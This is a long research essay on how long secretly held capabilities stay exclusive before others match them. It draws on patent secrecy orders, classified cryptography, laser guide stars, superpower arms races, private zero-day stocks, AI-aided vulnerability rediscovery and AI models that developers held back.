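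Most secrecy orders cover inventions that their owners developed with government involvement (FAS, 2016), so they don't take an invention from an unwilling private inventor. The Patent Office calls orders on private inventions in which the government has no property interest "John Doe" orders. FAS (2017) counted 39 of these among that year's 132 new orders. In 2024, none of the 356 new orders were John Doe orders, and 145 were of the mild, export-control type.

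### Eleven thousand wartime secrets

The United States once released almost all of its secret patent applications together. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the wartime secrecy program, which began in July 1940. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 patent applications. At the peak, the share was over half in cryptography, radar and synthetic rubber.

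Four agencies reviewed the patent applications. Any one of them could have an application made secret, but the patent office would lift an order early only if all four agreed. One official wrote in 1945 that reviewers were naturally cautious and tended to leave orders in place. Early releases were rare until that year. On November 30, 1945, after the war had ended, the patent commissioner canceled every order except those an agency specifically asked to keep. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

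Most of these wartime secrets lasted until the war ended, regardless of the invention's merits. The secrecy orders delayed patents filed in 1940 by an average of 2.5 years beyond the usual 2.3, but had no clear effect on those filed in 1945. Of the secret applications that Gross could trace to a patent, 93 percent had become patents by 1950 and 99 percent by 1960, but two on cryptography did not until 2000. About a quarter of the applications Gross identified had not become patents by 1979, either because their owners had abandoned them or they were still secret.

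To test whether the orders had kept the technology out of public view, Gross compared the secret patents with 13,131 patents that reviewers had formally considered for secrecy and decided not to restrict. A comparison with all other patents would have been misleading, because reviewers picked out the more important inventions.

To test for disclosure, Gross took the 1,143 word stems that first appeared in a patent title during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, and tracked how often each appeared in other patents and in the Google Books collection. "Radar", for instance, first appeared in the title of an application filed in March 1942. Until 1945, writers used the words from secret patents no more than the other new words. Use of the secret words then jumped and stayed higher for at least ten years. In books, new words from the comparison group showed no such jump.

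The orders and the wider wartime censorship evidently kept the technology out of print in the United States, but the test can't show whether an enemy had it. Britain and Germany both had radar before 1942, so American silence about radar did not mean that only America had it.

Secrecy also slowed later work that built on these inventions. Among companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office, Gross found that secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for longer. Gross found no such effect for the contractors, who could get permission to share their inventions with other trusted firms. The missing citations were mainly from patents filed three or four years later, and the difference then faded. Other inventors apparently lost a few years of follow-up work but did not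 overlook the inventions permanently.

To measure commercial use, Gross searched five editions of Du Pont's catalog for 572 new chemical terms from patent titles. Du Pont had received more secrecy orders than any other chemical company. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a given edition, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. If Du Pont was typical, products took between a few months and four years to reach customers after the orders ended. However, another firm may have sold a different chemical that did the same job.

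Some of the firms whose patent applications the government most often made secret stopped patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those that didn't sell to the government. Gross can't tell for certain whether the firms stopped inventing or started keeping their inventions as trade secrets.

The more recent secrecy orders seem to have slowed later work too. De Rassenfosse and colleagues could not count citations to a patent while it was secret, so they counted citations to the older patents it had built on. They matched these with similar older patents that had led to an unrestricted invention. When a secrecy order lasted at least three years, the older patents received about 40 percent fewer citations than the average during the secret period, and they did not catch up in the five years afterwards. The estimated drop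 was 29 percent in a different statistical model. Orders lasting less than a year, which had not delayed publication, had no measurable effect.

Both studies are consistent with the idea that secrecy slows rediscovery by denying rivals published work to build on. However, the citations measure only patents, so some of the missing inventions may exist as trade secrets. Still, the drop was, if anything, proportionally larger among firms that did no research for the Defense Department and had less reason to expect a secrecy order.

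### Public-key cryptography

Neither study could show when an outsider matched a secret invention. That requires individual cases, and the best known comes from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key that decodes it. The method depends on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers.

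James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, that delivering keys was a serious problem for the armed forces in the 1960s. Everyone thought it obvious that secure messages required a shared secret, so nobody at GCHQ had a reason to look for an alternative. Then Ellis came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report describing a telephone system in which the listener adds noise to the line to mask the speaker's voice, and subtracts the noise at the listener's own end. The system was impractical, but the recipient took part in the encoding and needed no shared secret. One night, Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and proved within minutes that they could in principle. Ellis circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970.

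A practical method took almost four more years. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks describes hearing about the problem six weeks after joining GCHQ in 1973 and finding the basis of a solution at home that evening. Cocks thinks it helped not to know how many people had already failed. In the scheme, the recipient chooses two large primes, *P* and *Q*, and sends out their product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N* and transmits the remainder after dividing by *N*. Only someone who knows *P* and *Q* can turn that remainder back into the message.

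Their colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found a different scheme, and later a simpler one that lets two people agree on a key over an open line. They start from a public number *x*. One sends *x*^*a* and the other sends *x*^*b*, each keeping their own exponent secret, and both can then work out *x*^*ab*. The arithmetic uses remainders, which makes it hard for an eavesdropper to recover *a* or *b*. Williamson wrote up the simpler scheme in August 1976, well after he thought of it.

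Outside government, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in a conference paper in June 1976, and in November they published a key exchange identical to Williamson's. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the method now known as RSA, of which Cocks's scheme is a special case, according to Ellis. The corresponding public discoveries came about six years after Ellis's proof, three years and five months after Cocks's method, and three months after Williamson's written account.

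GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997. By then rumors had circulated for years, and Cocks was about to give a public talk where someone would surely ask about it. As far as anyone knows, the outsiders had no help from GCHQ. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, and according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made a parallel discovery.

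GCHQ kept quiet for the 27 years between Ellis's proof and the official disclosure, but its lead ended well before then. Cocks found out that the lead was over when he read a feature on RSA in *Scientific American*.

GCHQ may not have had a working version of Cocks's method before it became public, if a working version means equipment that can protect real messages. The agency considered using the method but decided, correctly in Cocks's view, that it required too much computation for the computers of the day.

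The outsiders also made discoveries that GCHQ had not. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, never occurred to the British. Ellis concedes that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated another family of public-key schemes introduced by Hellman and Ralph Merkle. Businesses and private individuals have to deal with strangers they have no reason to trust, while users of a military network mostly don't.

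The starting date may be too late, since Schneier adds that we still don't know whether the US National Security Agency (NSA) had invented public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British. The official record isn't wholly reliable either. The NSA's tribute page, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits Ellis with the 1973 method, but Ellis credits it to Cocks.

### Differential cryptanalysis

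Differential cryptanalysis is a way to find a cipher's secret key. The attacker has the cipher encode many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and compares the results. The key affects both messages in a pair equally at the first step of the calculation, so it cancels out of the difference between them. This lets the attacker predict which differences will come up unusually often and use them to deduce parts of the key.

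An IBM team designing a cipher for commercial use knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM and the government published every detail of how it worked but not why the designers had built it that way. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the original team, explained the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He writes that after discussions with the NSA, it was clear that disclosing the design principles would reveal the technique, and that the United States would then lose some of its advantage over other countries in cryptography.

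The principles were mostly defenses against the attack. DES scrambles messages with eight lookup tables called S-boxes. The designers chose them so that a given difference between two inputs would produce any particular difference between the outputs at most a quarter of the time. If an attacker's pattern of differences passes through *n* active tables (those whose inputs differ), its chance of holding is at most about (1/4)^*n*, and the designers arranged the cipher to make *n* large. As a result, the best version of the attack requires the target to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which no real target would do.

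Outsiders reached the technique in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used part of the idea to break a simpler cipher. The same year, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, began investigating it. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES at a conference in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. The open discovery came 14 to 16 years after IBM's, and official confirmation took another four years.

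The secret lasted surprisingly long, given that the S-boxes designed around it were published and researchers had worked out several of the design rules from them. The silence also led many people to suspect that IBM and the NSA were hiding a deliberate weakness, which gave critics a strong motive to look for one.

There may have been too few outside researchers to find differential cryptanalysis sooner. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that when IBM submitted the cipher, nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyze it. IBM's own team must have been an exception, but academic research on breaking ciphers had hardly begun. Diffie and Hellman needed a new idea and some number theory, whereas finding differential cryptanalysis took experience attacking modern ciphers, which outsiders had to build up almost from nothing.

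Coppersmith does not say when the NSA first had the technique. If the agency already knew it in 1974, the NSA was the original holder and IBM's discovery was the first match. The NSA's exclusive period would then have ended in 1974, after an unknown length of time, and the 14 to 16 years would measure how long the two cooperating holders kept the technique from everyone else.

### Laser guide stars

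Turbulence in the air blurs the view through a telescope on the ground. With adaptive optics, astronomers measure the blurring of a bright star many times a second and bend a flexible mirror to cancel it. Few objects have a bright enough star nearby, so astronomers shine a laser into the upper air to create an artificial star, called a laser guide star, wherever the telescope is pointing.

The US military wanted sharp pictures of satellites and a way to aim laser weapons through the atmosphere. Julius Feinleib, who worked for a defense contractor, proposed an artificial star in 1981. The next year the physicist William Happer suggested making it in a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometers up. Robert Fugate's team tested a laser star at an Air Force site in New Mexico in 1983. Both proposals and the test were classified.

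In 1985 the French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie published the idea in *Feasibility of adaptive telescope with laser probe*. In 1987 Laird Thompson and Chester Gardner of the University of Illinois reported that they had made a sodium star above Hawaii. The government declassified much of the military work in May 1991, and Fugate presented the results at a meeting of astronomers.

Civilian researchers were four years behind the military on both the idea of making an artificial star with a laser and the first experiment. A complete system must also use the star to correct a telescope's images as they come in. Military teams had done this by 1989, and no civilian group had done it when the government released the work. The military was therefore alone in having the complete system for about two or three years, until the disclosure, and there is no way to know how long that period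 would otherwise have lasted.

Astronomers had an obvious reason to want a guide star and knew the same physics as the military, but they lacked money for large lasers and fast mirrors. This may be why they matched the military's idea and demonstration but not its working instrument.

| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Lag | Official disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years | 1997 |
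| Method based on prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | 1997 |
| Key exchange | By August 1976 | November 1976 | At least 3 months | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988–1990 | 14–16 years | 1994 |
| Idea of a laser guide star | 1981 | 1985 | 4 years | 1991 |

The median lag is four years, though three of the five rows come from one agency and one line of research. Dating the matches by the official disclosures would give lags of 10 to 27 years. In every row, the government did not acknowledge the work until at least four years after it was no longer secret, presumably because acknowledging it brought no benefit and might reveal what else the agency knew.

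The table has the same selection bias as other lists of rediscoveries, because it includes only cases in which someone outside the government made the same discovery and the government later acknowledged having made it first.

### Races between states

The philosopher Nick Bostrom assembled a different set of cases in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed the years in which various states first reached six military and space technologies, to explore whether one project could get far enough ahead of all others to dominate the world. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two states to reach each technology.

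| Technology | First state | Second state | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
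| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

The gaps range from under a year to five years, with a median of one year and a mean of two. Whole years are a crude unit here, because the first American satellite went up only four months after the first Soviet one, and the first American astronaut followed Yuri Gagarin by 23 days.

A stricter definition of a match lengthens several gaps. Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight in May 1961 did not reach orbit, and no American did so until ten months after Gagarin. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage fusion bomb like the American one until November 1955, three years after the United States. Dating missiles by their first successful long-range test, rather than by when they entered service, puts the Soviet Union first, in August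 1957, and the United States 15 months later. With these changes, the median gap is about two years.

Both figures are shorter than the four years for the classified discoveries, as expected, because the superpowers were racing each other with little secrecy about the goal. Each had an enormous budget and watched the other closely. Anyone could see a satellite pass overhead, and a nuclear test left traces in the air, so the second state usually knew that the capability was possible. It often had its own program well under way.

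The time it took a second state to get the bomb also doesn't show how long the others took. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France fifteen and China nineteen. The first gap is the right measure for a holder worried about one powerful rival, but the later gaps matter more if the fear is that many states will get the technology.

The US Air Force had a squadron of stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, ready for combat in 1983 and kept the planes secret until 1988. China was the next country to bring a stealth fighter into service, in 2017, 34 years after the American squadron was ready. Secrecy explains little of this gap, since nearly 30 of those years came after the US announced the planes. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published an essential part of the theory in 1962, and American engineers used a translation of his work to help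 design their plane. The Soviet Union did not decide to build such an aircraft, and later it lacked the money.

Adding stealth to the six cases leaves the median at one year but raises the mean from two years to more than six. Planners can therefore ignore such a case when estimating the typical gap, but not when estimating the longest a lead could last.

### The cases nobody can count

Secrets that governments are still keeping could change even the median. Suppose there were six other strategic technologies that one state has had for thirty years and no other has matched. Adding them to Bostrom's six as unfinished cases would raise the median from one year to five, and adding a seventh would raise it to more than thirty. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how many such technologies there are, if any.

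It is probably small for large machines, which need factories and test sites that satellites can photograph. It could well be larger for mathematics and code-breaking methods, which a few people can know and use for decades without leaving visible evidence. The two wartime patent applications that were granted only in 2000 were both for cryptography. The software flaws that intelligence agencies find and keep secret are a modern example.

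Other secrets last, as the forceps did, because hardly anyone outside is looking for the same thing. Civilians had little interest in sending coded messages without a shared key until computers began to connect businesses that had never met. If GCHQ had discovered how to do this in 1940, it might have kept the method to itself for thirty years without any special precautions. Under the same secrecy rules, its lead lasted only about three years in the 1970s, when outsiders had begun to need such a method.

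## Software vulnerabilities held in private

Secret software flaws are the best-measured withheld capabilities. In one private collection, exploits for these flaws lasted nearly seven years on average before the flaws became public, but about a fifth lasted less than a year. In 2026, software maintainers began reporting that AI tools were leading several people to the same flaw within weeks.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program, for instance by running their own code on somebody else's computer. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. As long as the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, it is a zero-day vulnerability, and an exploit for it works even on fully updated computers. Intelligence agencies and the companies that supply them keep such flaws secret because the maker would otherwise repair them.

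The evidence on secret cryptography and laser guide stars consisted of five dated cases. Software makers, by contrast, have records of thousands of flaws, usually with the date of each report. It is also fairly easy to tell whether two people found the same flaw, since both must point to the same mistake in the same code. Many makers encourage people to report flaws by offering rewards, through programs called bug bounties.

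### A private stock of exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analyzed 207 exploits that a private research group, which they call BUSBY, had developed or bought between 2002 and 2016. They think the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might have. By March 2016, 40 percent of the exploits relied on a flaw that had become public, and 38 percent relied on one that was still secret. For the rest, either the flaw's status was uncertain or programmers had removed it while rewriting the code, apparently without noticing it.

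Ablon and Bogart used 127 exploits with known dates to estimate how long an exploit stays secret. Others had made 63 of these public, and 64 were still secret. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for the exploits that were still secret, they estimated that a quarter become public within 1.5 years, half within 5.1 years and three quarters within 9.5 years.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017) estimates that privately held software vulnerabilities stay secret for an average of 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Some of the vulnerabilities in the study were still secret, so their full lifetimes were unknown. The report therefore extended the survival curve by assuming a constant hazard rate, which it estimated at 0.145 a year. The average life is the inverse of that rate, 1/0.145.

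These figures measure the time until a flaw becomes public. The holder may be the only one who knows about the flaw for a much shorter time, because a foreign agency could have found it too and kept it secret. Ablon and Bogart could compare the private stock only with publicly known flaws, and they say that comparing two private stocks would have been better.

Other features of the data make the exploits' lifetimes look too short. An exploit may depend on several flaws, and its lifetime is counted as over when any one of them is discovered. The group also left out 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations, and most of those were presumably still secret.

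The type of flaw, the kind of software and whether outsiders could read its source code made no statistically clear difference to how long an exploit lasted. The study observed only 63 exploits ending, so it could easily have missed a real difference. BUSBY had bought nine of the 207 exploits from outside researchers, and the flaws behind seven of them became public after about 17 months on average. Nine cases are too few to establish much, but at least one person outside the group knew about each flaw from the start.

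### Why 6.9 years does not match 5.7 percent a year

Ablon and Bogart also found that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.76 percent of a stock of zero-days within a year. People often quote this figure alongside the average exploit life of 6.9 years, but no single constant hazard rate produces both. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years means that 1 − e^(−0.145), or 13.5 percent, of exploits end each year. A yearly loss of 5.76 percent implies a rate of −ln(1 − 0.0576), or 0.059, and an average life of about 17 years.

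| | If the average life is 6.9 years | If 5.76% end each year | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public within a year | 13.5% | 5.8% | 21% |
| A quarter public after | 2.0 years | 4.8 years | 1.5 years |
| Half public after | 4.8 years | 11.7 years | 5.1 years |
| Three quarters public after | 9.6 years | 23.4 years | 9.5 years |

The lower number comes from a different calculation, which Ablon describes in slides also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. At the end of each year, one counts how many exploits in the stock have become public, removes them, and adds new ones to the rest. The 5.76 percent is the median of the yearly percentages.

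This method gives a low figure for three reasons. In a typical year, about 40 percent of the stock were exploits whose status was uncertain, whose flaw had disappeared in a rewrite, or whose software the maker no longer maintained. Excluding them would raise the rate to nearly 10 percent. New exploits had also been in the stock for less than a year when they were counted. Finally, a median gives little weight to a few bad years, which matter because the yearly percentages had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, more than the median.

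The measured rate of rediscovery also depends on the interval used. Counting every 90 days gives a median of 0.87 percent of vulnerabilities lost to rediscovery, while treating all 14 years as one interval gives 40 percent, so the same data can be used to argue that rediscovery is rare or common.

The assumption of a constant hazard is also doubtful. Ablon and Bogart's table of survival by age shows that 26 of the 127 exploits ended in their first year, a rate of about 0.23 a year. After that, 37 ended in roughly 320 exploit-years, a rate of about 0.115. Ablon and Bogart considered the hazard close enough to constant, given how few cases they had, but one would expect the rate to fall like this if the flaws were a mixture of easy and hard ones. The owner of a new exploit therefore has about a one in five chance of losing it within a year. Once an exploit has lasted a year, the chance of losing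 it in the next year is closer to one in nine.

### Counting duplicate reports

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead studied flaws that people had reported to the software's maker. They looked for cases in which two parties had independently reported the same flaw. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic.

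| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures, from October 2017. The first version, from July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and found that 15 to 20 percent of them were discovered at least twice within a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. Later in July, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged that two mistakes had been found.

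The most serious error concerned Chrome. Herr and colleagues had relied on the label "duplicate" in Chrome's database of flaws, but Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, had generated many of those duplicates by itself, and others were repeat reports from the same person. For the revision, they checked the duplicates by hand and counted only those with two different finders. The rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

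Herr and colleagues also removed a thought experiment about the US National Security Agency. The first version of *Taking Stock* combined the rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the agency held, and suggested that rediscovery of the government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. In the revision, they concede that nobody outside the government knows how its flaws differ from the ones in their data.

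Even the corrected rates are higher than most earlier ones. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) counted how often Microsoft credited more than one finder in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Herr and colleagues give the result as just under 8 percent in one place and 6.84 percent in another. They also cite a 2013 study that found 4.6 percent for Chrome.

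All these counts miss people who find a flaw after its developer has published a fix, because they have little reason to report it. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects might publish a fix within seven days. Records can also be incomplete. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but the project's records credit only one of them.

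The early cutoff affects how to read the study's finding that more than 60 percent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report. For Android, the share of flaws with a second finder was 13.9 percent after one month, 20.2 percent after three and 21.9 percent after a year. The curve flattens at least partly because makers have repaired many of the flaws by then, so the data leave out people who would have found them later. The flattening therefore doesn't show that a flaw still secret after three months is unlikely to be found by someone else.

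Some errors make these percentages too high. A finder may use several names to collect more than one reward, and researchers sometimes follow well-known colleagues to the same part of a program. But for a flaw that stays secret, the early cutoff probably matters more, so the true chance of a second discovery within a year is likely higher than these percentages.

### How far the two studies disagree

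Herr and colleagues estimated a rediscovery rate of 10.8 to 21.9 percent and called the gap with RAND's 5.7 percent striking. They particularly doubted RAND's figure that fewer than 1 percent of flaws are found by someone else within 90 days. The gap looks much smaller in RAND's survival data, where 21 percent of new exploits became public within their first year.

That agreement is partly luck, because RAND followed its exploits for a full year, while the duplicate counts often cover only weeks. Over equal periods, someone else would probably also find reported flaws more often than privately held ones.

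Bounty hunters are likely to find the same flaws more often than private exploit developers do, because they work on the same popular products, often with similar tools. Private developers have a motive to look where others don't, and Ablon and Bogart advise them to search the most complicated parts of a program, or, as one researcher put it, "the most annoying". Flaws that are harder to find also seem less likely to have a second finder. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 percent of its most serious flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1 percent in the next category down.

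More than half of BUSBY's exploits were for programs whose source code is not public, mostly from Microsoft, while Herr and colleagues studied open-source projects. However, RAND found that exploits had almost the same average life in both kinds of software, 6.5 years for open and 6.9 for closed, so whether the source code is public probably explains little of the difference.

Only one piece of evidence comes directly from a government's stock. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the National Security Agency. Of five serious flaws among them, others had already found one, and the software's maker had fixed it. Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into that 20 percent, since nobody knows what share of the agency's stock leaked. The leak ended the secrecy of the other four flaws, whereas BUSBY's researchers didn't think any of theirs had leaked.

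### The same tools find the same flaws

Ablon and Bogart pointed out in 2017 that many researchers could find even a well-hidden flaw if they all used the same techniques. In an extreme case from their own data, three of BUSBY's exploits relied on one flaw, which the same analyst had found three times without realizing it. The group noticed only when a public security notice described the flaw.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and eleven people each find ten of them at random. The chance that a flaw found by one person is also found by at least one of the other ten is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. Now suppose they all use a tool that can detect only 50 of the flaws, and each person finds ten of those at random. The chance rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent, even though each person still finds only ten flaws.

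Automatic testing tools, which feed a program junk data until it crashes, had this effect on a small scale long before 2026. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found it, even if the outsider used a similar tool, because an attacker could have used that tool too.

AI language models have since given many more people a more general tool for finding vulnerabilities. Wordfence, a company that pays for reports of flaws in software for WordPress websites, began asking researchers in November 2025 whether they had used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) puts the share of reports involving AI at 16 percent in the first week and about 66 percent by April. These figures are based on the researchers' own statements and don't show how many reports were duplicates.

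Finders and maintainers usually keep a software flaw secret under an agreed embargo while they prepare a repair. In April 2026, Lang (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, that the software company Red Hat was receiving duplicate reports during the embargo period from independent groups using language models. Jacob Bachmeyer had argued in the same discussion that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, since the model would give a similar answer to anyone who asked a similar question.

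In the same discussion in May, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once. The invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways, which suggests that the models are not simply repeating one another's mistakes. Valid reports can overlap because different people can find the same real flaw.

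A researcher named Anand reported a flaw that let people complete purchases from an online store without paying. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the company replied that Anand was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, which is about one new report every four days after the first. Anand asks how many others found the flaw and did not report it.

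This is a single case, and it looks more typical than it is because a flaw with eleven finders has eleven times as many people who can write about it as a flaw with one. For the same reason, asking researchers about their experiences will overstate how many finders the average flaw has. Bagnall's estimate is more useful because it covers all the valid reports to one project, but it is still one person's rough guess.

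The reports also don't establish that similar tools caused the duplicates. If extra finders turn up at random, as in Price's model of men reaching for apples, Herr and colleagues' 12.7 percent corresponds to an average of 0.14 extra finders per flaw, and Bagnall's one-third to 0.41. Three times as much searching would produce that difference, even if the new searchers all used different methods. The projects are too different to compare properly, but the calculation shows that a rise in duplicates could come from more searching, more similar searching or both.

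Systematic data for 2026 so far cover attacks rather than rediscovery. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws published in the first half of the year that were found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. CyberScoop (2026) reported that this was in line with the rate for all flaws published in that period. The rate would probably be higher if attackers were routinely using the same models to find the same flaws before makers could fix them. However, the count misses unnoticed attacks and unpublished flaws.

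According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Some of the remaining findings may be minor or mistaken. The others are a large private stock of flaws that someone intends to repair, and nobody has published how many of them outsiders have also found.

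Nobody appears to have repeated Herr and colleagues' count for 2026. Repeating it would require the dates of all reports to a project, including duplicates, and a record of which finders used AI and which models they used. Bug bounty companies probably already have much of this information.

RAND's 6.9 years is a poor guide to how long flaws stay private when a widely available model can find them, though no one has yet measured this. The figure describes exploits from a period when finding a hidden flaw usually took weeks of expert work and private groups could use methods that others lacked. Flaws that common tools can't find may still last for years. But a better model can make many of them easy to find on the day it is released, so a flaw's long survival would be little evidence that it will last another month. The same applies to flaws found with a model that only its developer has,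 as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, since they may all become easier to find when a competitor catches up.

An embargo is still useful even if several people already know about a flaw. Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to turn a published repair into an exploit, so it is more important for everyone to install the repair at the same time. In one test, Anand turned a published repair into an exploit in 30 minutes. If a maintainer gives up on secrecy and publishes a repair before users can install it, many attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves may be able to exploit it. This is one argument for giving defenders early access.

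## AI systems that their developers held back

AI developers have rarely kept a finished capability to themselves for long. In the four cases of withheld language models with the clearest dates, another group had something comparable within about two to seven months. The public sometimes waited much longer. Outside researchers could not get the weights of a model comparable to GPT-3 for nearly two years, and in October 2026 Anthropic still limited the full hacking capabilities of its Mythos models to users it had vetted.

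### GPT-2 and GPT-3

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it released only a small version at first. It released two medium-sized versions over the following months and the full model on November 5, 264 days after the announcement.

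Others caught up with GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. In mid-August 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large. On August 22 two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 online for anyone to download. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000, and they used free computing credits from Google. Their release made a model of this class generally available 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and 75 days before OpenAI released its own version.

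OpenAI had published a paper explaining how GPT-2 worked, so Gokaslan and Cohen needed data and computing time rather than a new idea to copy it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced his own copy in June 2019 but decided not to release it after talking with OpenAI. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, so counting it as the first match would give a date about two months too early.

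OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3. It published a paper in May 2020 and sold access through an online service, which earned money and let the company cut off customers who misused the model. According to Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Google's laboratory DeepMind trained a comparable model, Gopher, in November and December 2020, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it until a year later. Outside researchers could not obtain the weights of a comparable model until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

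Cottier found that the main obstacles were the cost of computing and a shortage of engineers who could manage training at that scale. Most followers knew what to do but could not yet afford it, as in the model of falling costs.

### Face recognition

In May 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built a tool for identifying people from photographs and had decided to withhold it. As far as he knew, Google had never before withheld a technology it had built.

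Outsiders could already do the same thing on a small scale. That August, Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented an experiment in which they photographed students on campus and used existing face recognition software to compare the pictures with Facebook profile photos. They identified about a third of the students.

In February 2016 the Russian company NTechLab launched FindFace, which let anyone match a stranger's photo with profiles on the social network VKontakte. Clearview AI, an American start-up founded in 2017, collected about three billion photos from websites and sold searches to the police. Most people first heard of it in January 2020, when Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year.

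Google's lead in face recognition lasted about two months if identifying students on one campus counts as a match, and nearly five years if a match means searching a large social network. The technology improved for everyone during much of that time, because neural networks made face recognition far more accurate after 2011. Even though Google held back, a small company could still build on published research and public photos.

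### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI began selling a first version of its reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024, but kept the training method secret. It also showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI's release. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release, it published the weights of the finished model, R1, with a paper describing the training. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. On a 2024 American high school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent and the full version of o1 scored 79.2 percent.

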